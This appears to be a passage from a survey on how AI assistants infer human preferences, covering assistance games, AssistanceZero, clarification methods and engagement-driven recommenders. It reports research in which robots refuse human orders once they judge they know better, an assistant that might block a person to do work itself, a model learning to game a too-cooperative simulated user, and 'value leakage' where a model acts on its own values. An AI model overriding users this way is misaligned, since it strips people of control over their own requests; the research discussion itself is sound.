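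The robot will get no more evidence, so it should do whatever is best for the average θ in its belief. Making 50 of each is worth 50θ + 50(1 − θ) = 50 whatever θ is. Making 90 paperclips is worth 90θ, and making 90 staples is worth 90(1 − θ). The robot should make 50 of each only if its average θ is between 4/9 and 5/9.

An expert acting alone makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. Making one of each is worth 1, which equals the best alternative only when θ is exactly 0.5 and is otherwise worse. A robot that sees two staples infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5, uses the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. It does this even if the expert only slightly prefers staples.

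Now suppose the robot takes one of each as a sign that the person values both about equally, and responds with 50 of each. The human then gets 1 + 50 = 51 in total. Two staples followed by the robot's 90 would bring 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ). One of each is better if

92(1 − θ) < 51, which means θ > 41/92, or about 0.446.

The same calculation for paperclips requires 92θ < 51, so θ must be below 51/92, or about 0.554. The average θ between these limits is 0.5, so the robot's interpretation is correct. Neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. The two approaches compare as follows for someone with a θ of 0.49.

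| Human makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 at first to gain 4.1 later. But only about 11% of possible preferences fall between the limits, so teaching raises the average total over all preferences from 69 to 69.3.

A reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether the result depends on the human and the robot being able to make different things. In this example, it does. If both could make 90 of one kind or 50 of each, the robot could do best by copying the human's best choice. Teaching helps when the robot will face choices that depend on details the human's own best action doesn't reveal.

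### Showing a robot around

In the paper's navigation experiment, both players had the same abilities but different starting points. For half of the available time, a simulated human steered the robot around a grid with areas of high and low reward. The robot then acted alone from a random square. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that area was and little else. A teaching demonstrator also visited a second good area, which helped the robot when it started far from the best one.

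To find a good teaching path τ, the researchers maximised

θ·φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward collected along the path. In the second, φ(τ) gives the path's feature totals, φ_θ gives the totals the robot would expect from someone with preferences θ, and η sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to teach. The robot learned by maximum entropy IRL. Across 500 random reward functions, with either three or ten features, the robot lost less reward after watching a teacher than after watching an expert, and it estimated the reward function more accurately.

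Teaching worked best when the robot expected the human to be fairly competent but not perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. One that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions that have the same best path.

The "human" in these tests was a program that knew how the robot would interpret its actions. Reviewers asked for evidence from real people, which the paper does not provide.

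### When to disobey an order

People also tell machines what to do, and an order is evidence about what they want. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared a robot that follows every order with one that uses orders to infer the person's preferences and then does what it thinks is best for them. They call the difference the autonomy advantage:

Δ = average of [reward from the robot's action − reward from obeying].

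Suppose the chocolate lover tells an assistant which machine to play and makes the usual softmax errors. An obedient assistant gets them 0.72 per play. One that has learned their tastes always plays A and gets them 0.80, an advantage of 0.08, but it refuses 22% of their orders. For a careless person with a beta of 1, the advantage rises to 0.23, and the assistant refuses 57% of orders.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that ideally infers what a person wants never does worse on average than one that obeys orders, and does better unless the person never errs. People who make more mistakes can eventually gain more from the inferring robot, but their orders are weaker evidence, so the robot takes longer to learn what they want.

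The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct. If the orders for C reflect a passing appetite, as in McFadden's account, the assistant overrides real wishes and its advantage disappears. The model can also lack a way to represent something the person cares about. For example, an assistant might track chocolate and nuts but not crisps, and assume that nobody dislikes chocolate or nuts. It will then rate A or C at least as high as B, whatever scores it gives the two foods. If someone who loves crisps keeps ordering B, the assistant will treat every order as a mistake.

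In simulations with ten actions and ten features, robots that were missing features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually gained the full advantage over blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

Whether a robot obeys also depends on how it infers preferences. A robot that plans with the preferences that make the person's orders most probable will obey a first order whenever some possible preference would justify it. A robot that averages over all the preferences it considers possible, weighted by their probability, may refuse because its prior can outweigh a single order. The first method is simpler and also copes better with a wrong estimate of how careful the person is, because that error only rescales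 the inferred scores.

Milli and colleagues use this property to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if it had inferred the person's preferences from that order alone. If it would often have refused, its model probably leaves out something that matters to the person, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary inferring robot when features were missing and just as well when they were not. Each decision was independent of the last, so the tests didn't cover orders whose consequences appear only later.

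### AssistanceZero in Minecraft

Researchers had previously solved assistance games only in small worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a simplified version of Minecraft, a building game, an assistant helps a person build a house from a blueprint only the person can see. The grid measures 11 by 10 by 10, and each space can hold one of ten block types, including air. Each player has over 20,000 possible actions, though most are impossible at any given moment. Both players gain 1 point when either places or removes a block correctly and lose 1 when either makes a mistake.

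Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from the rewards it receives without predicting what will happen next. Placing a block increases the reward on average only if the assistant is more than 50% sure that the block belongs there. An untrained assistant is almost never that sure, so it learned to build hardly anything. The rewards were also noisy because they depended on the human's actions as well as the assistant's. Rewarding only the assistant's actions helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could encourage an assistant to stop the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

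AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible future moves. AlphaZero knows the rules and what counts as winning, whereas an assistant knows neither the blueprint nor what the person will do next. A neural network therefore looks at everything that has happened so far and makes four estimates:

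- which actions look promising,
- how much reward is still to come,
- which block the blueprint has in each space,
- what the person will do next.

Before each move, the program simulates many possible futures. It tries an action, draws a likely human response from its predictions, and estimates the reward by averaging over possible blueprints:

estimated reward = Σ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) · p(θ | history), summed over blueprints θ.

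It then favours the actions that the search explored most. After each batch of games, the network trains to match the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the true blueprints and the person's real actions. The trained network performed equally well without the search, so the search is useful mainly for training.

This training needs a simulated person for the assistant to play with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them with a human assistant. Real players working alone finished 42% of a house in five minutes. Simulated players trained only to maximise reward, including one that approximated the softmax model, finished at least 96% but predicted people's actions poorly. Players trained to imitate the recordings predicted actions well but finished only 13–18%, because small errors accumulated. The best compromise, which used imitation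 to suggest moves and planning to choose among them, finished 44%. Assistants trained with players of this kind worked best with other simulated players, and those trained with the reward-maximising players worked worst.

The table compares the assistants on houses that were not in the training data.

| Assistant | Simulated player | House completed | Player's building actions | Share built by assistant |
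|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Imitation | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | Imitation | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | Imitation | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| None | Imitation with planning | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the player's next actions | Imitation with planning | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates a human assistant | Imitation with planning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | Imitation with planning | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

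The two imitation methods in the lower half correspond to an autocomplete tool and to supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions of a human assistant, so more recordings might have narrowed the gap. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human ratings, arguing that a rater can hardly judge a single step to the left or a single block out of context.

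After a practice round, sixteen people then each built the same house four times: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player. The order varied, and they did not know which assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others of the same kind, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

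### Asking before acting

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way, with messages as the actions, a written task as the hidden goal, and language models playing the user and judging the result. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes training of this kind. A language model summarises what the user wanted in each of many real conversations, and a simulated user then pursues that goal with an assistant that isn't given it. Judges that are given the goal check whether the assistant served it.

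An assistant can also reason about its uncertainty at the moment of use, without special training. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, present REVOIR, a method that helps an assistant built on a language model decide whether to ask a question or act. The model lists things the user might mean and weighs them against the conversation. It then imagines the answers to a possible question and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. It asks only if

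average value of acting after the answer − cost of asking and answering > value of acting now.

Suppose an assistant thinks a person is equally likely to love chocolate or nuts. Every machine then has an expected payoff of 0.5 for that person. If the assistant asks and gets a truthful answer, it can choose between A and C to match, which raises the expected payoff to 0.775, so a question is worth up to 0.275. After seeing the person play A once, the assistant is 94% sure that they love chocolate. The same question would now raise the expected payoff of a single play by only about 0.03, and may not be worth the interruption. Asking once could still be worthwhile if the assistant will choose a hundred times. A simpler method asks whichever question would reduce uncertainty most, so it might waste the person's time on details that don't affect which machine to play.

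In a test of household tasks with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a question-answering test where users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often rated asking no better than answering and waiting for a correction. Ordinary reasoning models adapted less well and asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned.

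### Helping without inferring a reward

An assistant can sometimes help without finding out what someone wants. If machines A and C are both broken, repairing them helps both chocolate lovers and nut lovers and doesn't harm anyone who prefers B. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train language models to maximise a person's empowerment, meaning their ability to bring about the changes they want. They argue that assistants trained by imitation or on inferred rewards tend to finish tasks alone when they should leave important decisions to the person. Their method, Empower, needs only existing text, not human feedback. To evaluate it, they built a test in which simulated programmers write code with an assistant's help.

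This approach avoids getting a person's values wrong because it doesn't guess them. It offers less guidance when the assistant can't keep every option open. If the assistant has time to repair only one machine, it needs to know whether the person prefers chocolate or nuts. The approach also doesn't help someone who has mixed up A and C, since they will misuse the machines once both work. It therefore suits tasks in which people can choose well for themselves and the assistant's main job is to remove obstacles.

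### Goals the designer left out

Assistance games assume that the set Θ contains the person's true preferences, but for the assistant that ignores crisps, it does not. Milli and colleagues' test can show that something is missing from Θ, but not what it is.

In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) let the set of goals change during a conversation. Someone may start by asking for cake ingredients, decide on a vanilla cake for twelve, and then add that it must be dairy-free. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals and discards those that no longer fit. In one version, the model also compares the remaining sets in pairs, and the program scores each set by the share of comparisons it wins. The assistant acts on the sets that score well and can ask about the rest. In tests on grocery shopping, household robotics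 and coding, the method matched users' intentions better than methods that did not track goals explicitly.

The assistant can now consider a wish that its designers never thought of, as long as the language model generates it. Ma and colleagues don't claim that the method will eventually find the right goals. If the model regularly leaves out some kind of preference, the original problem would return in a form that is harder to notice.

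### People who don't teach as expected

In an optimal solution to the game, the human knows how the robot learns and chooses actions accordingly. A robot that relies on this can badly misread an ordinary person. Suppose someone wants to solve a puzzle but gives up because they need a hint. If the robot assumes that the person plays the game perfectly, it will conclude that they never wanted to solve the puzzle, and it won't give them the hint. Likewise, a robot that builds a house and hides its flaws might take the owner's approval as proof that the owner doesn't mind hidden flaws, since a perfect player would have known about them.

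AssistanceZero avoids this assumption by training with a simulated player based on recordings of real people, so its success depends on how realistic that player is. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a simulated user that was too cooperative. It revealed the next part of its hidden goal whenever the assistant asked whether there was anything else to add. The assistant soon learned to ask little else, which earned high rewards in training but failed on tasks that needed precise questions. The researchers then trained it with a stricter simulated user.

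Ignoring the possibility of teaching has a cost too. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that an IRL robot can leave a person with no way to correct it. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked one block on another, and each will add one more. A low shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot initially gives the low shape a 20% chance. Someone who wants it will certainly place their block at the side, but someone who wants the tall shape might begin with either block. A block at the side therefore raises the chance of the low shape only to

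0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3,

and the robot completes the tall shape. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot also completes the tall shape. They cannot get the low shape whatever they do. The same happens whenever the starting probability is below one third, however rational the robot takes the person to be.

Their remedy is a robot that expects people to anticipate its guesses. Someone who wants the tall shape does best to place a block on top, which leaves no doubt, because a block at the side creates a small risk that the robot will guess wrongly. The robot can therefore take a block at the side as a signal for the low shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives optimal play if every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the human's reward. The paperclip game fails the second condition, since making one of each reduces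 the reward slightly.

One objection is that such a robot will misread people who aren't signalling. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control. In the block example, however, it does better overall than the IRL robot only if more than half of people signal. The IRL robot always builds the tall shape, which is what 80% of people want. The signal-reading robot always builds the right shape for people who signal, but does so only 60% of the time for people who don't, because half of those who want the tall shape happen to start at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method in simulation, so they did not measure how many real people would signal.

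### Agreeing on what actions mean

Even if both players expect the human to teach, they can misunderstand each other. In the paperclip game, making one paperclip and one staple could mean "I want staples", and making two staples could mean "I want both". That code would work almost as well as the original, provided both players used it. But if the human followed the original code and the robot followed this one, a human who cared only about staples would make two, the robot would add 50 of each item, and the human would end up with 52 staples instead of 92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their solution assumes the players coordinate perfectly beforehand, and that nobody can program people to follow an agreed strategy.

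*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a human and an assistant can develop a code through repeated play. In each round, the human sees a preference, which may differ from the last, and acts. The assistant sees only the action, responds, and then learns how much reward they both received. The number of possible codes grows very fast, and with ten preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of strategies. The paper's algorithms handle such games efficiently by having the human change strategy rarely while the assistant adapts quickly to each change.

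Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that a large class of apparently hard problems is easy. Progress may be slow, since halving the guaranteed shortfall takes roughly 16 times as many rounds. If the players start with a shared way of translating sequences of human actions into strategies for the assistant, halving it takes only about four times as many.

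These results remove the need for a prior agreement, but they still require the human to follow a suitable learning algorithm and the assistant to see the true reward after every round. An assistant that serves real people seldom sees that reward, and has to judge from their reactions how well it did.

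## Inferring preferences from everyday digital behaviour

Companies that run feeds, shops and streaming services judge how well they have served someone mostly by what that person does next. Their systems record far more clicks, viewing times, purchases and messages than any laboratory experiment could, and use them to predict similar behaviour. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that accurate predictions can hide a failure to learn what people want.

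### The smart pantry

One example is an imaginary "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and keeps the kitchen stocked. The manufacturer has no reason to push any particular food, because it earns money only if owners like the pantry enough to buy another or recommend it to friends. The pantry reliably restocks milk and finds new foods that the owner enjoys. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and used to cope by keeping only a few small bags in the house. Because the owner finishes every bag, the pantry orders larger bags, and then more of them. The owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

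Suppose the owner eats 90% of whatever Doritos are in the house each week, and the pantry orders 20% more than they ate so that they don't run out. Each week's stock is then 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times the last, so 100 grams becomes 466 grams after 20 weeks. The pantry never detects a problem because its prediction that the owner will eat 90% of the stock is right every week, and the data doesn't include the owner's wish to stay at about 100 grams.

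Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem. The designer's goal depends on a state of mind that the data don't measure, so the designer has to work backwards to it from behaviour. They compare this to reading sonar, where a submarine's instruments record only how long echoes take to return and the crew uses physics to turn those times into distances. Designers likewise need a psychological theory to interpret behavioural data, but they easily overlook this because a click seems to need no interpretation. More data would improve the pantry's predictions but wouldn't help it work out what its owner wants.

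Kleinberg and colleagues use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and they accept that nobody can measure this directly. This definition is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer needs assumptions of this kind to infer preferences.

*Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes revealed preferences, which behaviour suggests, from normative preferences, which people rationally hold. In one of its examples, workers tend to save more for retirement if the deductions come out of future pay rises than if they reduce present income. An algorithm that learned from the first arrangement would infer that people like to save, and one that learned from the second would infer that they don't, even if the workers had identical preferences. Another example is Netflix, whose users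 fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. Morewedge and colleagues call the preference for highbrow films a "should" and the preference for lowbrow ones a "want", and argue that algorithms learn the wants because they observe people at the moment of choice.

The problem also affects systems that imitate experts. A program trained on radiologists' diagnoses learns to predict what a radiologist will write, including when the radiologist is tired. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift. As far as they know, nobody building such programs accounts for fatigue, and the data typically don't include how long the radiologist had been working.

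### What people engage with and what they say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap on Twitter similar to the one in the fictional pantry example. The site ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, reposting and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. In February 2023, 806 users in the United States installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts the ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts, shown in random order, including whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

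The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the most recent posts, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
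| Reader wants posts like this, political posts | −0.18 |

Because both lists reflect whom people follow, users following angry accounts can't fully explain the differences. Twitter's experiments had found that ranking by engagement makes people spend more time on the site, so their behaviour favoured the algorithm. Their stated preferences favoured it only slightly overall, and went against it for political posts. The study is good evidence that behaviour and stated preferences conflict over political posts, but not that engagement is a bad guide to everything people read. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

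Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the same site after it was renamed X. They recruited 715 American users in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label which of 19 basic values, such as tradition or caring, each post expressed. They then compared participants' ranking of these values with the order in which the feed promoted them. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse.

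Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The feed's selection from those posts had a slight negative correlation with their values (−0.15). This correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain part of this. The posts people favourited or reposted tended to match their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats went slightly against their values. People often reply to argue. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted favourite. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of favouriting a post they agree with and a 1% chance of replying angrily to one they oppose. With weights of 1 and 27, the first post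 scores 0.20 and the second 0.27, so the feed ranks the second higher. If the user then replies, the algorithm becomes more likely to show them similar posts.

This account fits the data, but Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether replies cause the mismatch. Their records of individual engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people, and few of those actions were replies.

A platform can also change the behaviour it learns from. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment with a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The recommender treated the behaviour that the campaign prompted as a sign of what users liked and rearranged their feeds to match. This made the platform more engaging, and the effect continued after the campaign ended.

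### Why asking people is not enough

One response is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by sorting each participant's roughly twenty posts by that person's answers and keeping the top ten. The new selection contained less anger, partisanship and hostility. But nearly all the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person, around half of them selected for engagement, so a platform with more posts to choose from might find civil posts from opponents that people would welcome.

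Economists have long preferred behaviour to surveys because answers may not predict what people do, and because respondents may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. Morewedge and colleagues criticise the reliance on behaviour, but they also reject replacing it with stated preferences. People can often report which of two things they prefer without knowing why, so their explanations are unreliable. Someone who says they prefer serious films but watches comedies may have described the person they would like to be, and may really want a comedy after a day at work.

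A study of Facebook that Kleinberg and colleagues describe shows how hard it can be to decide whether to trust people's behaviour or what they say they value. In the United States, Facebook's main feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the content. Users said they valued both equally. They may have been telling the truth, in which case the feed had learned a bias they didn't endorse, or they may have been unwilling to admit to a racial preference.

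Two further findings support the first explanation without relying on what people said. Facebook's friend suggestions, which learn from more deliberate choices, didn't show the same bias. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Milli and colleagues found a preference for one's own political side in people's considered answers, so it may be a different kind of preference rather than a slip that more thought would correct.

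Researchers can make stated preferences more informative by forcing people to make trade-offs. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), participants scrolled through a feed for one minute, then divided ten coins among types of content according to how much of each they wanted to see. Because the coins were limited, participants couldn't claim to want more of everything. The researchers recorded a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that type of content one coin or none. However, one minute of scrolling is a small sample of anyone's behaviour.

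Kleinberg and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence. A platform could survey a small group, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and apply the result to similar people it hasn't surveyed. It might find that 50-year-old pantry owners regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes mostly don't. Platforms already use surveys in this way to some extent. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of experts from seven platforms who agreed that including survey answers can increase the number of users who stay. But platforms still rely mainly on engagement, because they have far more clicks than survey answers and companies that sell advertising gain from time spent on the site.

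Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest comparing quick behaviour with more deliberate behaviour, such as clicking on an article with reading it to the end or commenting on it. But replies matched people's values less well than favourites did, even though they take more effort. A designer therefore can't assume that actions requiring more effort better reflect what someone values, and needs to know what people use each action for.

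Even a clear comparison of someone's choices doesn't settle which ones to follow. Suppose the person at the slot machines wants chocolate when hungry but has the nut lover's tastes when choosing in the morning for the afternoon. They would mostly play A when hungry and C in the morning. An observer that saw only the choices made when hungry could predict them perfectly without ever learning of the conflict. Seeing both would reveal the conflict, but the observer would still need a reason to favour one set of choices over the other.

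### Language models that look for motives

Language models can interpret messages and screens that earlier systems could not, and researchers have begun using them to infer why people behave as they do. Three systems from 2026 make inferences that go progressively further beyond the behaviour they observe.

*PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies most directly on behaviour, using two months of records from 91 Android users, about 200 per user. Each record contains an instruction, the time and setting, the actions that carried it out and what was on the screen. The system groups records with similar wording and actions. It stores each stable group as a preference, and treats groups that also recur often, at similar times and in similar settings, as routines. If a user then makes a request without naming an app, the system can infer which one from their past choices. It also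 suggests routine actions, such as setting an alarm, before the user asks.

The researchers tested the system on the last fifth of each user's records. Annotators, not the users, decided which of these records showed a preference or a routine. With complete instructions, a language model scored 52.9 on a measure that penalises early mistakes most heavily. With vague instructions, it scored 26.6. Adding access to the stored preferences raised this to 42.3, recovering about three fifths of the loss.

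The system had more trouble judging when to offer help. It made a suggestion 49% of the time when the user needed no help, although the same model did so 62% of the time when it had only recent records.

No users tried the system, so none could object to its conclusions. The test also counts an inference as correct if it fits an established pattern of behaviour, so the smart pantry would score very well on it.

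*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) addresses the inversion problem directly. Its software takes screenshots as someone types and clicks. One language model describes what the person is doing, and a second looks for observations that recur or conflict and proposes a motive that would explain them. One observation can support several motives. The second model does this for each day and then across days, which helps separate lasting motives from those tied to one occasion.

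In the researchers' example, a student called Amy asks a chatbot to make her paper more theoretical and then rejects the result as "too pretentious". The system infers that she wants to show theoretical sophistication but worries about seeming inaccessible.

Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days and then rated statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. They compared the inferred motives with the output of an existing system that mostly reports facts.

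| Question | Inferred motives | Existing system |
|---|---|---|
| Does this reveal something important about who I am? | 1.17 | −0.37 |
| Is this accurate? | 1.30 | 1.72 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the extra depth didn't reduce accuracy, because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). With only nine people, that result can't show that the two systems are equally accurate. People might also give high ratings to a statement that would fit almost any student. In a harder test, participants would pick out their own statements from a set that included other people's.

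Twelve other people rated actions that an AI agent proposed for their current work. For someone writing a project report, an ordinary agent offered to draft an outline. An agent with access to the inferred motives offered to divide the work into small steps with breaks, because the person tended to switch to social media when unsure what to do next. Participants rated proposals based on inferred motives higher for addressing their underlying needs (4.60 out of 7, compared with 3.84), but rated both kinds equally useful in the moment.

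Participants' objections were mostly to how the system interpreted true facts. It presented one man's cooking with friends as a problem because it competed with his research. He agreed that the two competed but not that anything was wrong, and recalled wondering, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" A student observed only during her spring break said the system described who she was that week. Another participant found some of the system's statements "dramatized".

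In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) infer people's values from their private messages. Eighteen people uploaded a total of 79 chat histories with friends, relatives, colleagues and groups. The software splits each history into conversations wherever there is a two-hour gap. For each conversation, a language model rates how strongly the person expresses each of ten values, such as achievement, security and benevolence, or records that there is no evidence. The software then averages these ratings for each relationship, giving more weight to conversations that reveal more. Koo and colleagues call the results "demonstrated values" and don't treat them as estimates of what someone values deep down.

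In one check of the profiles, the software had to match conversations it had set aside to the right relationship using only the value ratings. It got 36.8% right, compared with 23.0% by chance. In a second check, participants answered questions such as whether they showed more achievement towards one person than another. Excluding neutral answers, they agreed with the software about the direction of the difference 71.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The questions covered only the largest differences the software had found for each person, so this figure is little evidence of how well it detects subtler ones.

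Participants gave these answers before they saw their profiles, so agreement between their answers and the model's results is stronger evidence than ratings of finished statements, because seeing the model's reasoning can change people's minds. One man found that some of his results were the complete opposite of his own answers, but after reading the explanations and the conversations behind them, he decided that he couldn't dispute the logic. It's unclear whether he learned something about himself or was just persuaded by the explanations.

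Other participants still disagreed with the model. It interpreted one man's effort to finish a task as concern for his group, when he "just wanted to get things done". It took a joke between another man and his mother literally. Several people pointed out that they discussed important matters by phone or in person, so their messages left out much of the relationship. Some had also withheld their most sensitive chats, where people may express their values most strongly. One participant said he valued achievement far more than his messages showed. A better language model wouldn't resolve these last objections, because they concern evidence missing from the data.

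### Assistants and recommenders launched in autumn 2026

Meta launched Muse, a free personal assistant, in September 2026. TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), which reviewed Muse's internal instructions, reports that the assistant maps its users and the people they know, including people who don't use it, and shares anonymised insights across its system. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), summarising a WIRED investigation, adds that the instructions call for hourly updates on relationships, personal history and ways to strengthen connections.

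The instructions are good evidence of what Meta wants Muse to infer, but not of how often its inferences are correct. Participants in the Value Faces study could open a conversation and explain that the model had misread a joke, but someone who appears in Muse only as a user's friend may not know the profile exists, and so would have no chance to correct it.

Muse's funding could affect how Meta uses these inferences. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Meta plans to take a cut of transactions. At least in the short term, it would then earn money even from purchases that users later regretted. Unlike the pantry's manufacturer, Meta would therefore have a motive to encourage such purchases.

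OpenAI's Dots, also launched in September, is a paid assistant aimed mainly at work. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* (2026) lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems among its tasks. When the journalist Casey Newton tried it, his assistant declined a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule and found his lease to help fill in an insurance document. These examples show that Dots can use someone's calendar and files to complete a task, but not that it builds up a lasting picture of what the person wants, since turning down a clashing appointment requires only the calendar.

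In November, Netflix began testing AI Discover, a feature that combines viewers' behaviour with what they ask for, with a small group of subscribers in the United States. Viewers choose a theme, such as "Something Light" or "Scare Me", and can ask for "Something Different" if the suggestions don't suit them (Moss, 2026, *Netflix launches new AI discover option to find what to watch*). The feature also uses viewing history, preferences and what is currently popular (Slashdot, 2026, *Netflix Launches First AI-Branded Content Recommendations Feature on TVs*).

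A promotional item, WebWire's *Netflix launches AI-powered discovery trial* (2026), attributes the feature to a "new intelligence layer" that "keeps learning". That description doesn't specify what the system learns or whether tonight's choice of theme affects next month's recommendations. The choice of theme gives Netflix information that viewing history alone can't, such as whether someone wants a comedy because they are tired or because their children are watching. But it records their mood at that moment, so the serious films on their watch list may remain unwatched.

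## When the observer's own values distort what it infers or does

Feeds and personal assistants misread people partly because clicks and messages leave out what people want. An assistant with its own preferences can go wrong in two other ways. If it loves nuts, it may assume that the chocolate lover does too, which psychologists call projection. Or it may know that they love chocolate and act on its own preference anyway. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues use the title phrase for cases where a language model's own values influence its answer against the user's wishes.

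The person gets 0.25 per play either way, so they can't tell from the result what went wrong. Telling the assistant "I love chocolate" would correct the projection but not value leakage, because in that case the assistant already knew.

### Projection as a starting guess

Suppose a nut lover thinks a stranger has a 10% chance of loving chocolate and a 90% chance of loving nuts. A chocolate lover plays A about 16 times as often as a nut lover, so one play of A raises the 10% to about 65%, and a second raises it to 97%. With this bad starting guess, the observer needs about one more observation than if they had started from even odds. Even if they had started at one in a million, they would reach even odds after about seven plays on average.

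An observer that initially gives zero probability to the person loving chocolate can never conclude that they do, but it still has to explain why they keep playing A. If it allows a 5% chance that they have mixed up A and C, it will raise that chance to 45% after one play of A and 93% after two. It will then play C for them to correct the supposed mistake.

An observer's own tastes are still some evidence about other people's. If it has no idea how common each taste is and counts itself as one person drawn at random from the population, Laplace's rule of succession gives a two-thirds chance that the next person shares its taste. The nut lover should therefore start by giving chocolate a 33% chance, and seeing A played once would raise that to 89%. This reasoning suits people better than machines, because an AI system isn't a random member of the population it serves.

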